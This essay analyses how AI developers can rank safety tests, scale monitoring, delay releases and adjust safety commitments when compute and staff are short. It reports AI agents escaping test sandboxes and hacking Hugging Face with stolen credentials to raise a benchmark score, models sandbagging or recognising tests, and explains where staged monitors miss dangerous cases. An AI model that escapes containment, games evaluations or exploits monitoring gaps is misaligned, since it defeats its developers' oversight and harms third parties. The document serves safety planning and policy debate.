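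The episode also shows that a list written only for a chip shortage may be of little use, because OpenAI's workloads were waiting for stronger isolation and for the engineers who could provide it. A developer should record how much compute, staff time and secure space each piece of safety work needs, so that the ranking still works whichever of them runs out.

### Ranking tests by what they could change

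A simple way to rank tests is to estimate three things for each: how severe the harm would be if the developer missed the danger, how likely the result is to change the release decision, and how much the test costs. Multiplying severity by the chance of a changed decision gives a rough value for the test, and dividing by the cost gives its value per unit of capacity:

value per unit = severity × chance of changing the decision ÷ cost

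The chance of a changed decision is the easiest of these to get wrong. Even a test of a very dangerous capability adds nothing to the decision if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. But a test can still be useful after a long run of similar results. OpenAI had rated its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity before Astra, whose release it slowed. A developer that had dropped its cyber tests because the results were always the same would have missed the result that mattered. The estimate should depend mainly on how quickly the capability is growing and how close the model is to a threshold.

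A plan for cuts should measure each safety task by how much it uses of whatever is scarcest, which is often time. The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking skills on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Ten runs with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $4,300, which is trivial for a frontier developer, but they would take almost 18 days if done one after another. The developer could run them side by side, but it would need more copies of the network and more people to watch them.

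Tests also have different deadlines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious risk only when a model is widely available, so developers can test for it close to release. A model that can act on its own or deceive its testers could do harm while still inside the company. Tests for these abilities need to come early, and postponing them until after a limited release defeats much of their purpose.

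A hypothetical case shows how the ranking works. A developer has planned tests that need 100 units of evaluation capacity, but two weeks before release it finds it has only 40. The model is a modest improvement on the previous one. The developer already has safeguards against biological and cyber misuse and will apply them to the new model whatever the capability tests show. Those tests could therefore change the decision only if they revealed abilities beyond those the safeguards were built to handle.

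The alignment audit in this plan looks for signs that the model would misbehave without anyone asking it to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes two methods such an audit could use before release: fixed tests for known kinds of failure, and AI agents that try to provoke new ones. The severity scores (0 to 10) and the probabilities are invented.

| Planned test | Cost | Severity | Chance of changing the decision | Value per unit |
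|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad screening | 5 | 10 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Safeguard red-teaming | 15 | 10 | 30% | 0.20 |
| Alignment audit | 15 | 8 | 15% | 0.08 |
| Repeat checks | 10 | 6 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Expert biology red-teaming | 25 | 10 | 10% | 0.04 |
| Long cyber tasks | 30 | 8 | 10% | 0.03 |

The developer can run the broad screening, the safeguard red-teaming and the alignment audit with 35 units, and use the last 5 for half of the repeat checks. It drops the expert biology red-teaming, the long cyber tasks and the other half of the repeat checks.

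Expert biology red-teaming comes fifth despite having the highest severity score. The biology safeguards will be in place regardless, so testing whether they work is more useful. A team that started with the most severe risk would have used 25 of its 40 units on biology, leaving too few to run both the screening and the safeguard tests.

The probabilities are guesses, so the team should check how far off they can be without changing the choice. If the screening always goes ahead, the expert biology test is worth including only when its chance of changing the decision is above 39 percent, almost four times the estimate in the table, so the staff don't have to agree on whether the chance is 10 or 20 percent.

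The plan should still allow new evidence to change the order. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers may set in advance how large an increase in scores triggers a fuller assessment. If the broad screening found such an increase in biology, the expert test would move to the top of the list, and the team would have to drop something else or ask for more time.

### What happens when a test is dropped

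Each dropped test needs a stated consequence for the release. In the example, they could be:

- **Expert biology red-teaming:** the developer assumes that the model can give dangerous help and keeps the full safeguards on for everyone, including researchers who would normally get a version with fewer restrictions.
- **Long cyber tasks:** the developer limits how long the model can work unattended. If the team hasn't finished the tests within 30 days of release, only vetted customers keep access.
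- **Half of the repeat checks:** the developer treats any score close to a threshold as if the model had crossed it.

Without these consequences, the quickest way for the company to get a clean report would be to test less. The restrictions give product managers a reason to want the missing tests finished, because finishing them gets the restrictions lifted.

Developers already use parts of this approach. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some may adopt safeguards sufficient for the full range of possible results, then continue detailed testing during a limited release. OpenAI has a similar rule for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If testers can't overcome the sandbagging, the company may use a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do. A developer could treat a missing result the same way, although the upper estimate would be harder to choose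 without a score.

Postponing a test until after release makes most sense when the company can quickly withdraw or restrict the model and the harm would build up gradually. A rise in attempted fraud, for example, would give the company time to react, but a single successful attack on a power grid might not. A promise to finish the cyber tests within 30 days may therefore be too weak for a model that might be capable of such an attack.

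The order changes if the developer has no cyber safeguard. A dangerous result would then stop the release, so suppose the chance that the long cyber tasks change the decision rises from 10 to 60 percent. Their value per unit rises to 0.16, just below that of safeguard red-teaming. But the screening, the cyber tasks and the safeguard red-teaming would together need 50 units, and the developer has only 40.

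Picking tests in order of value per unit no longer gives the best selection. The developer has to compare complete selections, adding up severity times chance for every test in each. The original selection scores 6.5. A selection of screening, cyber tasks and half of the repeat checks scores 7.1, even though it leaves out the safeguard red-teaming. The difference is small, and it disappears if the chance for the cyber tasks is below about 53 percent, so here the staff would have good reason to argue about that estimate.

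A ranking can help a developer use 40 units well, but it can't replace the missing 10, and neither selection supports a full public release. If the developer runs the cyber tasks and gets a reassuring result, it still won't know whether its biology safeguards work on the new model. It could offer the model to vetted customers, but it would have to block biology questions and, without an alignment audit, unattended work. If it skips the cyber tasks, it has to assume that the model is dangerous, and with no safeguard to rely on, it has to keep the model inside the company. OpenAI's framework is stricter for the most dangerous capabilities and requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for a Critical model.

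### Cutting the cost of monitoring

Monitoring is harder to fit into such a list because it uses resources continuously. A developer can reduce this use by monitoring in stages. A lightweight detector examines everything and passes suspicious cases to an investigator that uses more resources.

In OpenAI's system, for example, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two further stages. Reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use in suspicious cases, and investigative agents can then read the whole record and decide whether a person needs to step in.

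With two stages, the total cost is:

total cost = c1 + f × c2

Here c1 and c2 are the compute used by the detector and the investigator, relative to the compute that the monitored model uses, and f is the fraction of traffic that the detector passes on. If the detector uses 1 percent, the investigator uses 500 percent, and the detector passes on 2 percent of traffic, the total is 1 percent plus 2 percent of 500 percent, or 11 percent. Running the investigator on all traffic would use 500 percent.

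OpenAI's 20 percent estimate for its own monitoring is also relative to the compute being monitored, and it varies substantially between workloads. With the example's figures, a developer would reach 20 percent by passing on 3.8 percent of traffic. OpenAI's estimate doesn't separate the stages, so its detectors may pass on less than that to investigators that use more compute.

In the example, the investigator accounts for 10 of the 11 percentage points of compute overhead. A developer that needs to save compute will therefore be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, the level of suspicion at which the detector passes a case on. If this halves the traffic passed on, from 2 to 1 percent, the total overhead falls from 11 to 6 percent.

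With the new threshold, the detector misses more dangerous exchanges. Suppose that a million exchanges include ten in which the model does something dangerous. The detector flags 20,000 exchanges at the old threshold, including nine of the ten, and 10,000 at the new one, including seven. The developer saves 10,000 investigations, almost all of them into harmless exchanges, but misses two more dangerous ones. A better investigator can't make up for this, because it only examines the exchanges that the detector flags.

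Whether two more missed cases are acceptable depends on what the model is doing. A developer could raise the threshold for a chatbot that answers questions about recipes and leave it unchanged for an agent that can run code on the company's network. Keeping the threshold low everywhere also has drawbacks. In a companion report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum notes that very sensitive systems often refuse harmless requests and slow down the service.

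Detectors also differ in how much compute they need. Probes, which are simple classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, need the least. Training a separate language model as a classifier takes more, and instructing a general-purpose language model to do the job often takes more still. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better, but they are slow. However, engineers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model, so a developer that is short of engineers at release could fail to get them ready in time.

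Another way to save compute is to run the monitored model less. Suppose a workload uses 100 units, monitoring uses another 20, and only 108 are available. The developer could keep the whole workload and cut monitoring to 8 units. Or it could cut both by a tenth, to 90 and 18, and the monitoring would stay just as thorough. A plan that ranks safety above speed should make the second option the default.

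If a developer has to reduce live monitoring, it should at least keep logs. The Frontier Model Forum describes logs as potentially cost-effective because developers can search them later for patterns that live detectors missed. A later search can't stop an attack in progress, and keeping users' conversations raises privacy problems. But when capacity recovers, the team can use the logs to examine activity it didn't monitor at the time.

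The last stage needs people. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts is false. In September 2026, when a model in training reached the live internet, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today. This is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, in which the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran the replay. The quick response in September depended on somebody being available, so a team that lost its night shift could respond hours later even with the same detectors.

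### Risks that fall off the list

A developer can rank only the dangers it has thought of and calculate the value only of tests that exist. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before making it a main category in its Preparedness Framework. It puts sandbagging and the ability to undermine safeguards in a separate group for further research, partly because some of these dangers are still hard to measure. In a shortage, a team that works strictly down a list of existing tests would spend nothing on these dangers.

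Ranking workloads by risk can also leave a dangerous one unmonitored. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal use of its models, which it considered the riskiest workloads. The monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This is probably the best evidence against relying on a planned order, because the serious incident came from a workload that OpenAI's risk-based monitoring had left out.

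Supporters can answer that the mistake was to leave some workloads with no monitoring. Staged monitoring makes that unnecessary, since a detector with 1 percent overhead can cover everything while the more resource-intensive investigators concentrate on the cases most likely to matter. A similar rule would help with tests. In the 40-unit example, the developer could give the last 5 units to someone who didn't write the list, to look for dangers it omits. The developer would lose the repeat checks, but these are worth little in the calculation.

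The formula also ranks tests higher when they use fewer resources. Broad screening comes first in the example largely because it uses only 5 units. That is reasonable while the screening can still detect a change. But the best models eventually score almost perfectly on many question sets, and a test that every new model passes can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Such a test has almost no chance of changing the decision, so the developer should drop it however few resources it uses. In practice, teams may keep such tests because they are easy to run and make a report longer.

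Fixed alignment tests have a related weakness, because developers usually write them after discovering a particular failure. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI studied models that often reason about being tested and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, not less often as one might fear. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them, but it was a less reliable measure of how often a model would misbehave.

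A developer may skip a resource-intensive test near the bottom of the list, such as a threat simulation, at every release, and each decision to skip it will look sensible. The developer could prevent this with a rule against skipping the same test at two releases in a row. It could instead run the most resource-intensive studies on a fixed schedule, such as one biology simulation a year, regardless of what it plans to release.

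The most troubling objection is that monitoring is getting weaker, and close monitoring is the obvious thing for a developer to promise in place of a test it can't finish, such as an alignment audit. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) tests of frontier models before release. Many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

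Replacing a test with monitoring could be safe when the developer writes its plan but unsafe by the time it uses the plan. The developer should check the monitoring on the model it is about to release, for example by planting 50 known cases of misbehaviour in ordinary traffic and counting how many the monitors catch. If they catch fewer than the plan requires, the developer has to complete the test, restrict the model or delay the release.

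## The case for restricting or delaying the model until the work is done

A developer that can't finish its safety work on time can postpone the release instead of cutting the work short. Supporters of delay see the release date as the most flexible part of the plan because the company chose it. If a biology evaluation needs 20 business days and the testers have had eight, a delay can give them the other 12, which even a very good ranking of tests can't do.

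The main argument is that a delay costs much less than a serious mistake. Suppose that 15 more days of testing would cost a developer $20 million a day, or $300 million in all. If the model is dangerous and nobody notices, it will do $100 billion of harm, and the extra tests would catch 60 percent of such dangers. The delay is then worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is higher than:

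$300 million ÷ (60% × $100 billion) = 0.5%

These figures are invented, and the real ones would be hard to estimate. But the developer bears the whole cost of a delay, while most of the harm would fall on other people. Executives who count only their own company's losses will therefore release too early, so supporters want the delay to be automatic.

Delaying the model also gives product managers a stronger reason to help end the shortage than restricting some uses would, because a delay holds up their whole launch.

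Postponing the release is one of five steps a developer can take, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

| Step | Who can use the model | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume it has crossed a threshold and apply the safeguards | Everyone, with some uses blocked | Users may get around the safeguards |
| Limit access | Staff and vetted customers | A vetted customer may misuse it or lose control of an account |
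| Delay release | Staff only | It may do harm inside the company, or someone may steal it |
| Limit internal use | Testers and selected researchers | It may escape from a test environment |
| Pause training | The same people, but it gets no more capable | Existing models are as dangerous as before |

### Assuming that the model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic took the mildest step in May 2025, when it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined whether the model had reached that level, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*. Under its framework at the time, an ASL-2 model might give instructions for making biological weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. An ASL-3 model could significantly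 help people with basic technical knowledge make them. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, didn't need the ASL-3 safeguards.

Three months earlier, in February 2025, the company had delayed a release over a similar doubt. Shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety team warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the launch, even though rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

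A short delay works well when a few more days of testing can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. As models get closer to the threshold, test results are more likely to stay ambiguous, and the developer may do better to apply the safeguards and use its testers' time to check them.

The developer can do this only if the safeguards are ready. When Anthropic couldn't apply the ASL-3 measures immediately, its rules called for a temporary solution, such as weakening the model or postponing its release. A developer might make the model refuse all questions about virology until a more precise filter was finished. Students and doctors would lose a useful tool for a few weeks, but everyone else could use the model.

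A developer also needs a way to tell that the model hasn't crossed the next threshold. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including tests that would give early warning, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company released Opus 4 without publishing those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protection. That may well have been correct, but outsiders had less to check it against without published warning tests.

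### Limiting who gets access

If a model's safeguards might not hold against the general public, the developer can release it to a smaller group first. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, and Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon in October. OpenAI planned a narrower restriction for Astra, the model whose hacking skills had worried the company in August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model would be widely available, but only a small group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. Other people who defend computer systems would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

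Limiting access also reduces the amount of safety work needed, which is especially useful in a shortage. A developer might have reviewers who can examine 400 alerts a day and monitoring that produces one alert a day for every 5,000 users. A release to ten million people would then produce 2,000 alerts a day, most of which the reviewers would never see. The developer could instead admit two million people, which would produce the 400 alerts a day its reviewers can handle, and admit more as it hires reviewers.

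Companies already turn customers away when they run short of compute to serve them. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. It did this to protect service for existing subscribers. A developer could likewise close signups when it runs short of reviewers or monitoring compute.

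### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI took all of the more severe steps within a few weeks. In July 2026 it was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with weakened refusals so that testers could see what they could do. The models were supposed to solve the problems inside a closed environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get data that would raise their score, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

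Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's test agents escaped from their environments at least three times in three weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

People disagreed about what had gone wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the word "rogue" because OpenAI had assigned the models a hacking task and given them the tools for it. Khlaaf blamed the way developers reward models and the limits of sandboxes. In *AI #178*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw severe misalignment, because the models had worked around restrictions that were plainly meant to stop them. Mowshowitz argued that better supervision would not remove a model's tendency to do that, and that OpenAI should be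 prepared to restart training with a new approach and not proceed until it had found a fix.

OpenAI's restrictions on running code began on 20 July, when it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also followed the breach, but OpenAI's accounts don't give the pause's exact dates.

Then, on 7 August, OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It based this finding on several days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although Astra had not been involved in the breach, OpenAI paused any internal work with it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)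 suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

When OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, it was using smaller training runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models were aligned. It restarted its largest run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level. This is good evidence for acting while in doubt. If the company had waited for confirmation, its staff would have worked with Astra for another three and a half weeks under weaker controls. OpenAI also decided that the new safeguards were good enough for release and launched the model within days, although some of its tests had been inconclusive.

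The delay's effect on the model is harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. These differences are large, but they are between two different models, and OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects. OpenAI did not publish results for Astra from before the delay, which would have shown what the extra weeks added.

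### Where the compute went

A pause frees chips as well as time, and supporters would like the developer to use those chips for the missing safety work. OpenAI has published some unusually detailed data on what happened to its own chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that at first, between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips still running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models were used to test safety and security improvements. But total compute for reinforcement learning had fallen sharply, and the company doesn't give a figure for how much compute safety work gained.

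After OpenAI required Astra to run in more secure environments on 7 August, compute for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in a week. Compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

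Researchers largely switched to training and experimenting with other models. Some of those experiments may have been about safety, since a team can study alignment on an older model. But OpenAI doesn't report safety experiments separately, and says only that researchers found other uses for the chips. The data also cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether other safety work gained compute. On this evidence, the restrictions slowed work on the most dangerous model without clearly adding safety capacity. OpenAI published the figures on the same day that its chief scientist said no company should keep scaling at maximum speed, as Constantin reported.

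There is better evidence that people moved to safety work. In November, OpenAI reported in a second post, *Research acceleration*, that the weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who changed subject. Growth picked up significantly after the breach, but the 77 percent includes six months of growth before it, so the pause can't account for all of the increase.

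A contingency plan should therefore say in advance who gets the freed resources. For example, a rule could give half of a paused model's chips to its unfinished evaluations and to alignment experiments, and the rest to serving customers. No one could use any of the chips to train another frontier model until the pause ended. Engineers would have to make sure that the chips suited both purposes. Customers would probably use the added capacity, since OpenAI was turning away subscribers a few weeks after it restricted Astra.

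### Anthropic's delay

In August Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios, although three weeks earlier it had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. By the end of November Anthropic had delayed its next model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies had to slow down enough to steer it safely. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and delayed the full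 internal deployment of one.

Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. They would have been difficult to spare if pretraining had started in November. This is the clearest published case of a developer using a delay to add staff to safety work, and staff are the hardest resource to replace.

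The new staff will need time to learn any specialised testing, but much of the work Anthropic describes is closer to ordinary engineering. The company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but even minor flaws are worth removing before a model that is good at hacking runs on the same network.

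The condition for ending the delay is weak. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Reports of the announcement give no measure of satisfactory progress, and Anthropic, which wants to train the model, will decide whether it has made enough. METR, which began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement made in October, could provide a check. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

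A stricter version could name the conditions. For example, pretraining would begin only after the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) were inside the restricted clusters, the monitors had caught 95 percent of a set of planted misbehaviours, and METR had confirmed both. The company could still choose easy tests, but it would have to pass them before pretraining began.

### Dangers that restrictions can miss

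Applying a safeguard because nobody has finished a capability test saves less work than it seems to, since someone also has to check the safeguard. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 percent is a considerable improvement, but it means that 8.5 percent of the test requests succeeded against the model's own refusals. If an attacker tried ten different methods and each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is:

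1 − 0.915^10 = 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds filters and account monitoring to the model's refusals, so the true figure could be much lower. Measuring it takes skilled red-teamers, whom the developer may be short of. Safeguard red-teaming took 15 of the 40 units in the example from the planned order. A developer that also can't run that test has to take the more severe step of limiting access.

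Misuse filters screen for dangerous requests from users, so they also do little about a model that misbehaves without being asked to. The Hugging Face breach involved no malicious user. OpenAI now treats misuse and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to a cyber disaster, each with its own safeguards. According to the company's later tests, its production safeguards at the time would probably have stopped the breach, but they were switched off for the evaluation, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes.

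One difficulty with holding a model back until testers finish is that the delay does not make the testing itself safer. To learn what a model can do, testers often have to remove its safeguards and encourage it to attack something, so evaluation can be among the most dangerous uses of an unreleased model. If secure environments are scarce, longer testing could even give the model more opportunities to escape.

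Supporters can answer that the restriction should depend on which test is missing. A hypothetical developer could write these defaults into its plan:

- **A misuse test is missing:** apply the strongest available misuse safeguards. If nobody has red-teamed them on this model, release it only to vetted customers.
- **An alignment test is missing:** don't release the model as an agent, and let staff use it only with full monitoring and no access to the internet.
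- **There is no secure environment for a test:** don't run the test or use the model for anything else that could cause the same harm. If the next training run is likely to make the model better at it, pause that too.

The last default can stop work on a model that later turns out to be harmless, only because the company has not built a secure enough environment to test it in. But it would also make secure environments a priority for everyone who wants the next model, which would probably get them built sooner.

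A delay can also be wasted. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone, so there was not much to study. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, the work would cover alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), testing and better day-to-day operations. All of this requires people, so if a developer postpones a launch by a month while its four virologists are busy elsewhere, it will have the same gap in its evidence at the end.

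### Rivals and waiting periods

Companies most often object that a rival will move ahead. This happened to Anthropic, which finished the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. TIME estimated that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected that it had been right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

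Scott Alexander makes a more general version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10 percent, and only if the company kept its researchers and chips out of use. More likely, the researchers would join competitors, cloud providers would rent the chips to someone else, and progress would speed up. The most cautious company would also lose its influence over the others.

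This is a strong argument against a company stopping for good. It is much weaker against a delay of two or six weeks, because researchers are unlikely to resign over a postponed training run and the company keeps its chips. OpenAI's compute stayed busy throughout. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would erase about half of a three-month lead.

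Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Shares move for many reasons, and these had fallen below their offer price the week before, so one good day doesn't prove that investors welcome delays. But the rise is a prominent counterexample to the claim that the stock market would never tolerate one.

A delay that applies to every company would largely remove the problem. Amodei proposes a law that would bar a new frontier model from helping to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days, and it may lengthen that period. The aim is to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was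 much of the reason.

A waiting period slows development by less than its full length, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one, the time lost in a wait of w days is:

time lost = w × (1 − 1/g)

| Wait | New model makes research 10% faster | 50% faster | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 day | 5 days | 7 days |
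| 60 days | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 8 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The wait therefore has little downside when a new model is a modest improvement, and more when the model would greatly speed up research, which is also when testers most need the time. Even so, a 14-day wait includes only ten business days, half of what the European *Code of Practice* suggests for most evaluations. A 60-day wait would include about 43 business days.

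Companies will be tempted to make exceptions. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Waiting for the newest model is a smaller sacrifice than losing such agents altogether, but the answer suggests that a long wait would be unpopular. The rule also applies only to using a model for AI development, so a model could still escape during a cybersecurity test on its first day, as OpenAI's did in July, unless the developer restricts testing separately.

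An industry-wide wait needs government support, because agreements between competitors to slow down may be illegal without it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September proposal for a slower pace. President Trump rejected it, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back. Until that changes, a developer can adopt a short wait alone, as Anthropic has, but a 90-day wait would be much harder to defend to its own staff if its rivals don't wait at all.

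## The case for adjustable safety requirements

The longer a developer waits while its rivals carry on, the harder waiting becomes, and the same is true of following any burdensome safety requirement that rivals don't share. People who favour adjustable requirements therefore want safety frameworks to state in advance when developers can loosen a requirement, when they must tighten it, and who decides. They expect developers to relax some rules in a serious shortage regardless of any promises, and would prefer that developers do so openly.

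### Promises that didn't last

Advocates of adjustable requirements draw much of their evidence from Anthropic's policy. The first version, from 2023, required the company to test its models every three months. In a public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round in 2024 three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step.

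The three-day delay probably did little harm, but Anthropic found that the schedule itself pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods, so it extended the interval to six months. A developer with too few testers can waste their time on a fixed requirement like this. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a rule that set aside 1 percent of compute for drawing out a model's abilities and adopted a general requirement to match the effort a likely attacker would make.

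Later changes mattered more. In March 2025, two months before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests by the time it reached ASL-3. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place.

GovAI concluded that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It stopped short of calling Anthropic's 2026 rewrite an improvement, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

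### A careful developer among careless ones

Anthropic bases its current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), on a different argument. It reasons that the total danger depends on what every developer does, and that if one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

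One company's safeguards have a limited effect on the total number of attacks when most attackers use another company's model. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack. 900 of them use a careless company's model, whose safeguards stop half of them, and 100 use a careful company's model, whose safeguards stop 95 percent. In total, 455 people get help. Raising the careful company's rate to 99 percent would reduce that number by only four, and lowering it to 80 percent, perhaps to save reviewers' time in a shortage, would increase it by 15.

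A rival's carelessness might justify a looser misuse filter, but the argument is much weaker for accidents. A model that breaks out of a test environment does damage whether or not a rival's model has done the same. If two companies each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of a disastrous escape, the chance of at least one escape is about 4 percent. Either company can reduce that to about 3 percent by halving its own risk, even if the other does nothing. A developer therefore can't use a rival's carelessness to justify weaker monitoring of its own agents.

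### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI wrote an exception for careless rivals into its Preparedness Framework in 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must also:

- conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
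- publicly acknowledge that it is making the change;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

Being more protective than a careless rival is not a high standard. In the example, the careful company could cut its figure from 95 percent to 51 and still be ahead. But 499 people would then succeed instead of 455, an increase of almost 10 percent, which OpenAI could hardly call meaningless. The condition about overall risk therefore matters more, but outsiders can't easily check it because OpenAI makes the assessment itself.

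The clause would be of little use to a company short of testers. Confirming that a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected requires testing the model, red-teaming its safeguards and comparing them with OpenAI's. A company that can't fully test its own model is unlikely to have people free to test someone else's. The clause also applies only to safeguards, so OpenAI couldn't use it to shorten an evaluation.

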